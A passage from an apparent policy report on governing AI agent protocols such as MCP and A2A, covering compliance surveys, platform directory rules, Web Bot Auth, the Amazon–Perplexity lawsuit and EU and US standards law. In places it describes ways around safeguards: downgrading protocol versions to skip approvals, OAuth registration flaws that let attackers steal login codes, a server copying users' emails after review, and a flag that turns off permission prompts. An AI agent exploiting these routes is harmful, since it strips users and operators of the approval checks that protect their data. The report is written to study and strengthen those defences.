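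A client could avoid the confirmation rule's approval field by claiming to use a protocol version from before the rule existed. Bucknall and colleagues note that attackers on the internet have long exploited continued support for outdated versions. An operator can prevent this by refusing older versions for destructive tools, which is simple to program because requests now include their protocol version. The operator would then have to turn away customers who hadn't updated.

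A2A has the same weakness. Its Python kit handles versions 0.3 and 1.0 over all three connection methods, as Ghumare explains. That makes migration easier, but if the bookkeeping firm required approvals only in version 1.0, someone could avoid them by sending the deletion job in the old format.

### Surveys of MCP in use

The figure of more than 70,000 MCP servers comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) and is a count of potential servers. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added entries from a commercial registry and two public lists. The total was 73,338 by February 2026. Stein then removed duplicates and unstarred projects, used a language model to discard anything that wasn't a server, and kept only servers that clearly described their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

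This is good evidence of what developers have published. It doesn't show how many of the servers are running, and it leaves out private servers inside companies. Stein classified tools from their descriptions and didn't test whether any server followed the specification.

Stein also found that tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The trend suggests that the confirmation rule would affect more and more tool use, although only 3,854 servers had download data, downloads don't measure how often tools are called, and most of these changes aren't destructive. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If coding agents write most new servers, the examples and defaults in the kits may influence more code than the specification does,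 because coding agents tend to copy working examples.

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidate servers, found through two search engines for internet-connected devices, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. About 41% offered their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth. The researchers examined some of the open servers and found that most appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

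They then tested logins on 119 servers and found a client-registration flaw in 115, or 96.6%. Nearly all of these let anyone anonymously register a client with any return address. An attacker could register an address they control, persuade a user to approve the login, and receive the code that gives access to the user's account.

That percentage can't be generalized to all servers with OAuth. Of the 2,428 such servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, the older method that MCP has since deprecated. The researchers chose their 119 from that group, so every server in the test used the feature they were testing. They also had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were probably better protected than average. The 115 flawed servers are about 5% of all the OAuth servers they found. The true share is probably higher, but the study can't show by how much.

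The flaws found in this study also don't always break a rule. Zhou and colleagues recommend turning some of the relevant advice into MUSTs, which would be unnecessary if the specification already required it. Their result on PKCE is better evidence about compliance. PKCE is a one-time secret that stops a thief from using a stolen login code, and MCP has required clients to use it since March 2025. Yet 81 of the 119 servers accepted logins without it or with a weakened form, so a client could ignore the requirement and still get in.

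The same study found a flaw that matters to anyone designing approval screens. On 72 of the 119 servers, the login page didn't show users where the login code would go, so they gave consent without seeing the detail that would have revealed an attack.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a newer survey, drew on eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and actively tested 414 of them. Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, and 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. The equivalent figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, counting servers with no authentication and those with fixed keys. The samples are too different to conclude that security got worse between the two surveys.

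Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later. Many were probably experiments. Because servers disappear so quickly, any percentage of "all MCP servers" is unstable, and a certificate could easily outlast the server it describes.

All three surveys cover only MCP, so they can't show how many A2A agents sign their cards or check credentials. Zhou and colleagues leave A2A for future work. The surveys also couldn't measure how often assistants ask before deleting something, because the prompts aren't visible to servers. To measure that, someone would have to install the main assistants, give them destructive tasks and record how often they ask first.

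### Compliance across a chain of agents

Overall compliance can be poor even when compliance at each step is high. Sending the invoice job to the bookkeeping firm could involve five steps: the assistant asks the user for approval, it sends the approval over A2A, the firm's agent keeps the approval with the task, that agent attaches it to the tool call, and the server checks it. If the steps are independent and each complies with probability *p*, all *n* comply with probability *pⁿ*. If each step complies 90% of the time, about 59% of tasks (0.9⁵) comply at every step. For 95% of tasks to comply at every step, each step must comply about 99% of the time (0.95^(1/5)).

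| Compliance at each step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

In practice, the steps are rarely independent. If all five steps ran the same faulty kit and failed on the same tasks, 90% of tasks would still comply, compared with only 50% if their failures never overlapped. Shared kits therefore improve average compliance, but one bug can affect everyone at once, as the malformed addresses did.

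The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad, which is wrong if the server refuses calls that lack a valid approval. If each of the first four steps works 90% of the time, at least one fails in 34% of tasks. If the server checks 90% of calls, about 31% of tasks end in a refusal, which is annoying but deletes no invoices, and only about 3% (0.34 × 0.1) end in a deletion without valid approval. This assumes that no client sends a false approval, but it is still a strong reason to get the server's check working before improving the earlier steps.

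### Signs that a rule exists only on paper

Someone judging whether the confirmation rule has any effect should look for these signs of trouble:

- The conformance suite has no test for the rule, or lists it as an exclusion.
- The tests send only valid calls, so software without the check passes too.
- The official kits leave the check off by default, or leave each developer to write it.
- Servers accept calls in older versions of the protocol, and nobody has set a date to stop.
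- Server logs contain no refusals, even though many different clients connect.
- Approvals arrive within a fraction of a second, at all hours, and nobody ever declines.
- The only compliance figures come from the companies that have to comply, or they count organisations that "support" the protocol.

No single sign is conclusive. For instance, a server might have no refusals because all its clients behave well. The quickest check is to call `delete_file` on a test server without approval and see whether the file is still there afterwards.

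## How platform rules strengthen or override protocol rules

Companies that control access to users, or to a popular website, write their own rules, and these often determine whether a protocol's advice has any effect. For example, MCP makes labels on tools optional, but Anthropic requires them for servers listed in Claude's directory of connectors, and OpenAI requires them for servers listed in ChatGPT's directory of plugins.

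### What the two directories require

Anthropic set out its terms in a directory policy dated 15 April (Anthropic, 2026) and also publishes a review checklist for developers. OpenAI's equivalent documents for ChatGPT are its *Plugin guidelines* and *Remote MCP server review requirements*.

| Subject | MCP specification | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only and destructive labels | Optional | Compulsory where they apply | Compulsory, each set to true or false |
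| One tool that both reads and writes | Allowed | Rejected | Each operation needs its own tool |
| Length of tool names | SHOULD be 128 characters or fewer | 64 or fewer | No set length |
| Tools that transfer money | No rule | Banned without written permission | Banned, but plugins may sell physical goods |
| Publisher's identity | No rule | Verified contact details | Verified person or business |
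| Checks after listing | None | Ongoing review | Repeated scans of tool definitions |

Many developers have broken the rule on labels. Missing labels accounted for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*. A developer whose app OpenAI had rejected over its labels asked in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, whether reviewers also expected a label that OpenAI's documentation called optional.

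OpenAI also defines "destructive" more broadly than MCP does. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so sending an email could count as additive. OpenAI treats sending a message as destructive if it can't be unsent, and it treats a deletion as destructive even if the user can undo it. A server normally sends the same labels to every client, so a developer who relabels tools to satisfy OpenAI will probably change what Claude's users see too.

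Neither company's review guarantees that the labels are true. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test every tool only if Anthropic later moves the connector to "Verified" review. In both categories, Claude can run tools labeled read-only without asking the user each time. An automatic scan would probably catch a read-only label on a tool called `delete_file`, but it might miss the same label on a tool called `tidy_folder` that deletes files.

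After publication, OpenAI periodically fetches a server's tool definitions. It holds back new tools until they pass automated checks, and keeps the old definition of a changed tool in place until the new one passes. But the calls go to the developer's live server, and OpenAI has no copy of the code, so the publisher of the fake Postmark server could have started copying users' emails without changing any tool definitions.

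### Four ways a platform can treat a protocol rule

Sometimes a platform enforces what the protocol already requires. MCP servers MUST validate their inputs, and Anthropic tells developers in its checklist not to accept invalid data silently. The developer of a server that breaks MCP's rule can therefore lose the listing, when they might otherwise face no consequence.

Cloud services and browsers also add stricter rules, as the platform with compulsory labels does. Amazon's cloud service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, lets a company write policies that a gateway checks before it passes on a tool call, so the company could block `delete_file` even if the model decides to call it. Google announced in December 2025 that the agent in its Chrome browser would check with the user before completing a purchase or sending a message. That rule applies on ordinary websites, where there are no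 MCP messages for a protocol rule to govern.

A platform can also let people ignore an optional rule. Under MCP, a person SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call, but the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turns off permission prompts. Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment. Running in such an environment is arguably a good enough reason for an exception, which a SHOULD allows, but nothing makes users follow the advice.

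Finally, a platform can replace an open protocol with its own arrangement, as OpenAI has done for purchases inside ChatGPT. Only selected marketplaces can offer its Instant Checkout, which uses a protocol that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. Other plugins must send buyers to the merchant's website because OpenAI does not let them embed another company's checkout. A merchant that prefers AP2, the payments protocol now at FIDO, can use it on its own site but not inside ChatGPT.

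### The confirmation rule with and without prompts

If the invoice folder's developer applies for a place in Claude's directory, the developer has to separate `delete_file` from the read-only tools and label it as destructive. According to Anthropic's checklist, destructive tools always prompt the user for confirmation. The user is therefore asked to confirm when the assistant tries to delete last year's drafts, as the confirmation rule calls for, although MCP only recommends it. Anyone relying on this should test it by choosing any "always allow" option that Claude offers and checking whether the next deletion still prompts.

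OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the labels in a similar way. According to Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), the command-line version can run a read-only tool without asking but always requires approval for one labeled destructive.

If the same user connects Claude Code to the same server and turns off the prompts, the server receives the same call as before, but nobody has approved the deletion. If the protocol required an approval field, an honest client would have to report a standing permission, and the server's operator could refuse to accept that as approval for a deletion.

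OpenAI's guidelines warn that labels don't replace human confirmation for irreversible operations, and its *Security & Privacy* tells developers to use the host application's prompts for destructive actions. But the strongest form of confirmation, in which the server requires a signature from the user's phone for every deletion, could be awkward under OpenAI's review process. Reviewers need a demonstration account that they can enter without a code from someone's phone. If they also needed a phone to approve deletions, they might be unable to complete the test, so the developer would have to build them a separate way to approve deletions.

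A server can also limit the powers it offers users. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which protects users even when the client never asks for approval. About 17% of users have turned it on, according to a Model Context Protocol post from March.

### How a site can verify an agent with Web Bot Auth

Many agents use websites through a browser and never call an MCP tool. The site's owner has to work out whether a visitor is a person, a useful agent or a scraper. Software normally identifies itself with a line of text called the user-agent string, but any program can send another program's string, including that of an ordinary browser.

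Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, replaces that claim with a signature:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and includes an expiry time, and the request also points to the company's published key.
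3. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. A copied signature fails at any other site, and fails everywhere once it has expired.
4. The site admits the agent, limits it or turns it away.

The check shows only which company's key signed the request, not who the user is, whether the user approved a purchase, or whether the agent will behave. A site that trusts the company may let its agent skip puzzles meant to stop bots, which gives the company a reason to sign. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, and Amazon added signing to AgentCore's browser in late 2025.

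But signing also makes an agent easier to block. An operator that expects websites to block its agent does better if the agent looks like an ordinary browser, so Web Bot Auth works best between companies that already want to deal with each other.

### Permission files for websites

Once a site's operator knows who is visiting, they still need a way to state what agents may do. Robots.txt covers which pages a crawler may fetch, and the AIPREF group's work covers what AI companies may do with the content, but neither lets the operator specify which buttons an agent must not press.

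*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file, `agent-permissions.json`, in which a site sets rules for agents. Each rule names an action, such as clicking, and the part of the page it applies to. A site might let agents press "Post" no more than ten times an hour, or require a person's approval before an agent follows a link. The file can also contain instructions in ordinary language, such as a ban on messaging other users, and can point agents to an MCP server that does the same job as the page.

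If the invoice folder had a website, its owner could allow agents to press "Delete" only with a person's approval. That would extend the confirmation rule to agents that don't use MCP. But it would have the same weakness as MCP's advice, because the site receives the same click whether or not anyone approved it. The limit of ten posts an hour is much easier to enforce because the site can count posts.

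Marro and colleagues accept that compliance is voluntary. They suspect that many agents would follow such rules if sites published them, as the large search engines follow robots.txt, and that sites could then concentrate on blocking the rest. They aim the file mainly at shops, booking services and document collections, and expect less interest from sites that depend on advertising. Amazon is a shop that also sells a lot of advertising, which may be one reason it has been so reluctant to admit other companies' agents.

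In both schemes the site makes the final decision. It can refuse an agent that has a valid signature, and it can later block one that has obeyed every line of the permission file.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it wouldn't allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, without a user-agent string that would have shown when the assistant was active and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

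In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Asking users for approval could not have settled the dispute, because nobody doubted that they had agreed.

The appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the judges based their decision on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon from there. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who enters a computer system. The judges concluded that this person was the user and that the assistant was the user's tool.

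Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for the assistant's actions because its servers directed each step. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the judges in that case had assumed, without examining the point, that the company had access. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users liable for helping with a crime.

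The decision doesn't cover other facts or other kinds of legal claim, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* points out that site owners may now have to depend on such terms and on technical barriers.

On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's next attempt to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied more on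 contract law and accused the company of misleading the appeals court.

*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. The latest ruling, which became public on 1 December, cut some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove these mobile claims, which may depend on whether the app reaches Amazon in the same way as the browser in the August decision.

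For now, a user's permission may protect an agent's maker from an anti-hacking claim, but it doesn't oblige the site to serve the agent. Similarly, the confirmation rule can show that the user wanted the invoices deleted, but the company that stores them can still refuse requests from that assistant.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced a Personal Agent Protocol in October 2026, a month after Amazon blocked Muse. Their partners are Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, but not Amazon.

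The Paypers describes a session that starts on a company's website, where the agent finds out what the company offers. The agent can begin as a guest, for example to check stock. If the task needs an account, the customer signs in on the company's page or uses credentials already set up with the agent, and chooses between read-only and write access. The login uses OAuth. The company then decides whether the agent should use its web pages, an interface such as MCP, or the company's own agent.

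This would answer much of Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself or respect a store's decisions, because it would give the store more control. A store could still refuse all agents.

In October the partners were still planning to publish version 0.1 of the protocol, hold design workshops and release a reference implementation. No specification seems to have appeared by early December. The partners haven't said which organisation, if any, will govern the protocol, so outsiders have no published procedure for proposing a rule or appealing against a decision.

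The choice between read-only and write access is too coarse for the confirmation rule, because a customer who lets an agent rename invoices might also have let it delete them. The partners describe limits on specific actions as a possible later addition. Anyone who wants deletions to need separate approval would do better to ask for that at the workshops, before companies have built products around the simpler choice.

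### Enforcement speed and favouritism

Platforms can act much faster than protocol bodies. The confirmation rule couldn't realistically enter MCP before September 2027. Anthropic could add it to its directory policy in an afternoon, because that policy already binds listed developers to any future changes. Many servers still had no labels a year after MCP introduced them, but a directory can reject an unlabeled server the day a developer submits it.

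That power covers only servers listed in the directory, since ChatGPT and Claude both let people connect unlisted ones. It also gives some of the companies on AAIF's board power over their competitors. OpenAI can remove a plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice", and a developer appeals by replying to OpenAI's email. OpenAI also asks in its guidelines that plugins offer something its own products don't already do. If it built an invoice organiser into ChatGPT, a bookkeeping firm's plugin could break that rule even if the plugin was safe.

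Anthropic has responded to the worry about favouritism. It charges nothing for a listing, runs one review process for everyone and promises not to recommend one connector over another. The Verified label complicates these useful commitments a little, because Anthropic chooses which connectors to consider for it, partly by how useful they are to Claude's users, and only Verified connectors can show embedded websites.

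Amazon's case shows how hard it can be to separate safety from commercial interest. Amazon told the court that Perplexity's assistant created security risks, but it also has its own agents to sell. Perplexity, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, said Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. The appeals judges found Amazon's security evidence limited. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. This is a reason to ask for evidence when a platform excludes a rival on safety grounds, though it doesn't prove that Amazon's concern was a pretext. A company that stores millions of payment details has good reason to be careful about unknown software.

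There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has used safety review to keep out a rival's server. The risk of such misuse is greatest where a rule depends on a reviewer's opinion. Anyone, including a rejected developer, can check whether a label is missing or whether a server accepts a deletion without approval. Supporters of the confirmation rule should therefore ask directories to adopt it with a public test and to publish how many servers fail.

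A platform can also supply the evidence that MCP's maintainers want before they change the protocol. MCP lets developers attach their own fields to a tool's definition, and the maintainers recommend trying an idea that way before proposing it. A company that runs both a client and a server could use such a field to mark tools that need a record of approval, then count how often users decline. Other companies' clients would ignore the field until MCP adopted it. GitHub and OpenAI did something similar when they based a draft proposal for labels about trust and sensitive data on gaps they found while running MCP in their own products.

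## How governments use, require or bypass protocol rules

A directory can make a protocol's advice compulsory only for the servers it lists, while governments can bind many more parties. Lawmakers, regulators and judges seldom write technical rules from scratch. They usually use a specification that engineers have already agreed on, so a voluntary rule can have legal consequences that its writers never planned. A government can also bypass the protocol and give orders to the company that runs the model, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026.

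### How a specification gains legal force

Governments can require a protocol most directly by naming its specification in a law. The Freedom of Information Act lets US agencies incorporate a published document by reference if the Director of the Federal Register approves, but the approval covers only one edition. Suppose a regulator required MCP's September 2027 version, which included the confirmation rule, for software that handles tax records. By the end of 2029, MCP would probably have released four newer versions, and the regulation would still require the old one. A regulator would do better to require the result, such as a person's approval before each deletion, and accept MCP as one way to achieve it.

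EU product law works roughly like that, through a "presumption of conformity". The law states a goal, and regulators presume that a company has met it if the company follows a recognised standard. The company may choose another method, but must then show that it works. If the confirmation rule had this status, following it would be the easier way to meet a duty of human oversight.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1996 already directs US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in buying and regulating unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Without a new statute, an agency could write the confirmation rule into its next contract for AI assistants, much as the government once required HTTPS on its own websites. Suppliers might then ship the feature to everyone, though large ones often keep separate versions for government customers.

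Courts can also use a specification as evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the classic American case, two tugs with no working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution. Following common practice therefore gives a developer some evidence of care, but not a complete defence, and the other side can argue that a developer who ignored it was careless.

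A lawyer for someone whose invoices vanished could already point out that MCP's tools page recommends confirmation prompts. The argument would be stronger if the page required them with a MUST. But many software contracts cap the developer's liability, and US courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts the destruction of data as damage only if the owner doesn't use the data professionally, so it could cover family photographs but not a firm's invoices. EU courts will presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement set by law, but a MUST in MCP is not a legal requirement.

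### Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system or general-purpose AI model that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, provided the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Two of the requirements for high-risk systems resemble parts of the confirmation rule. Article 12 requires that a system be able to log events automatically. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop the system, and that its design help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A prompt that users approve without reading would be a poor way to meet Article 14.

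JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, record-keeping and cybersecurity. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025, and its first draft harmonised standard, on quality management, reached public enquiry that October. The lack of standards was a major reason for postponing the high-risk duties they were meant to support. According to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review, an amendment now in force moved those duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

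Most uses of agent protocols, such as tidying invoices, fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. An agent that screens job applicants is covered, and if it can delete applicants' files through MCP, its provider will need some form of oversight for those deletions. The Act doesn't require any particular message format, though. Its most useful provision for a protocol may be Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools to agree in writing on the technical access and information the provider needs. A provider could use that agreement to require a commercial tool server to check for approvals. Suppliers that offer their tools to the public under an open-source licence are exempt, except for suppliers of general-purpose models.

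A foundation's specification can't be a harmonised standard. EU Regulation 1025/2012 reserves that status for standards that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI write at the Commission's request. One of them could adopt MCP's text or refer to it, and ISO approval would make adoption easier. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can also write "common specifications" if the standards organisations fail to deliver, and it could borrow from an open protocol to write them.

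The same regulation also lets the Commission identify technical specifications from other non-profit bodies as suitable for public contracts, as it did in 2014 for several from the IETF, including IPv6 and DNSSEC. The specifications must come from an open, consensus-based process that doesn't favour any particular stakeholder, a requirement that would be difficult for MCP to meet.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices, is likely to affect MCP's software sooner than Article 40 does. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers of commercial client applications will have to protect data against unauthorised access and manipulation, and they too can rely on harmonised standards. The Linux Foundation seems to fit the law's category of "open-source software steward". A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with regulators,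 but regulators can't fine it. The law will give European regulators a reason to talk to the foundation about how its code handles security, though none of these duties requires a confirmation prompt.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The main US effort on agents is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs it but can't order companies to follow its guidance. NIST launched the initiative on 17 February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its aims as wide adoption of agents, secure and compatible systems, and continued American dominance in the technology. NIST plans to support industry-led standards, protocols maintained by open-source communities, and research on agents' security and identity.

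According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the National Science Foundation invests in the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols, through an existing grant programme. A group that needs money to prototype the confirmation rule could ask whether it qualifies.

NIST has so far published questions and principles but no standard for agents. Its most detailed document is a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put MCP first on a list of standards that a demonstration project might use. They asked how to connect an agent's identity with a person's when the person has to approve something, and how to trace an action back to that approval so that nobody can later deny it. A signed approval would answer both questions. They planned to begin with agents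 inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which pose the greatest risk to the invoice server.

By August, NIST was warning about agents that ask for approval too often. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo compare such an agent to an attacker who floods someone's phone with login requests until the person taps "approve". They favour narrow permissions and approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions. This supports the version of the confirmation rule in which a user approves a limited job in advance.

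Fisher and Galluzzo also worry that an agent could use MCP's elicitation feature to collect passwords, though MCP already bans asking for them in a form.

NIST followed with ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses, and that the principles now cover use by consumers as well as companies. Under the principles, agents should have minimal, temporary and revocable access, people should be involved when the stakes rise, and agents shouldn't be able to alter the record of their actions. NIST accepts that today's standards don't fully meet the principles. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide, with examples built from commercial products.

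Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts that the voluntary guidance will become a de facto standard, and some states already attach consequences to NIST's work. Texas, for example, offers a defence under its AI law to a company that finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's framework for managing AI risk. If the practice guide included a server that blocks unapproved deletions, supporters of the confirmation rule could cite it as a government example and perhaps copy its code. As a member of AAIF, NIST can also raise the subject in the foundation's working groups.

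### Whether AAIF passes the official tests

The 1996 procurement law favours standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies". Circular A-119, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget last revised in 2016, lists five attributes that such a body's process must have.

| Attribute | What the circular asks for | AAIF and MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms | Mostly. Anyone can propose a change |
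| Balance | A broad range of parties, with no single interest dominant | No. Platinum members employ all the Core Maintainers |
| Due process | Published procedures, notice, time to comment and a fair way to settle conflicts | Partly. The procedures are public, but some comment periods are very short |
| Appeals | Impartial handling of procedural complaints | No outside body hears them |
| Consensus | General agreement after fair consideration of objections | Partly. Groups discuss objections, but leaders can veto the result |

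On this reading MCP fails the test, mainly on balance and appeals, where the IETF does much better. Agencies could still buy products that use MCP, because the circular lets them use other standards when no suitable consensus standard exists. But they would lose the benefit of the legal preference, and a competitor with a properly approved standard could use that against MCP.

Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should generally base technical regulations on relevant international standards. A regulation that follows such standards is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2000 the WTO committee in charge of the agreement adopted six principles for developing international standards.

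| Principle | AAIF and MCP |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Good. Proposals and drafts are public |
| Openness to all WTO members' bodies, including when setting policy | Partly. Anyone can contribute, but the top tier is full |
| Impartiality and consensus | Weak. All eight platinum members are American |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Strong. Developers already use the protocols widely |
| Coherence with other international work | Fairly good. MCP builds on OAuth, but could overlap with future IETF work |
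| Attention to developing countries | Limited. Contributing online is free, but the voting tiers are expensive |

Openness could matter most in a dispute. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body decided that the group behind a "dolphin-safe" tuna label wasn't an international standards body, because new countries could join only by invitation. AAIF lets companies from any country join, so it has a better case than the tuna group had, though a challenger would point to the eight closed places. It's also uncertain how far the agreement applies to agents, because it covers goods and many agents are online services.

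AAIF could fix most of this by opening its top tier, adding an independent appeals panel and reserving some seats for users. Sending a finished specification to ISO would be easier. It would give governments an international standard to cite without changing who controls the next version of MCP.

### Official standards in China and at the ITU

The ITU's technical standards, which it calls Recommendations, are voluntary until a country adopts them in law. One from 2025 sets out what agents built on large pre-trained models should be able to do and how to assess them. A government could use it when choosing a supplier, but it isn't an alternative to MCP's message formats.

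In China, a standard can easily become a legal duty. The country's Standardization Law requires companies to follow mandatory national standards, while recommended ones are voluntary. Bucknall and colleagues note that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has begun to develop standards for agents.

China can make a technical rule compulsory within months, as it did with the labelling of AI-generated content. In March 2025 Chinese regulators issued labelling rules and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which covers both visible labels and hidden information in a file's metadata. Both took effect that September. If regulators treated approval records the same way, an assistant sold in China might need an approval field in a Chinese format before MCP had a standard format for one. Companies such as Huawei, which uses A2A in HarmonyOS,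 would then have a strong reason to ask the A2A project for a compatible extension.

### What competitors may agree about safety

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for customers but also agree on the text of MCP. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh standard-setting's harm to competition against its benefits, which are often large. Courts are much less lenient when a company uses the process against a rival.

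In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let stand a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit. It and other steel companies had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held an engineering society liable after volunteers with ties to a market leader issued a letter that cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's boiler device. Nor is safety a general excuse for limiting competition. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

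A confirmation rule that goes through MCP's public process, rests on documented risks and leaves companies free not to adopt it should be fairly safe under competition law. The EU's competition guidelines similarly ask for open participation, a transparent process, no obligation to comply and fair access to the standard. Legal trouble is more likely if the rule accepts approvals only from certain companies' devices, or if assistant makers privately agree not to sell agents that work unattended. Server operators should also decide separately whether to refuse clients that don't send approvals, because if several agreed to shut out one assistant, its maker could call that a boycott.

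A 2004 US law limits damages against standards organisations that notify the authorities of their work. A successful plaintiff recovers its actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part. It defines a standards organisation by the five attributes in Circular A-119, so an appeals process and better balance would help AAIF in court as well as in procurement.

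The legal risk became more visible on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

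The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and courts normally require more evidence than similar statements by competitors. The alleged agreement to slow development is also quite different from the confirmation rule, because it would limit what companies sell, while the rule adds a feature to a product they keep selling. Still, the lawsuit may make company lawyers more nervous about any joint safety commitment, which is another reason to keep the discussion in MCP's public records.

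### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter barred any foreign national from accessing them, including those inside the US and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

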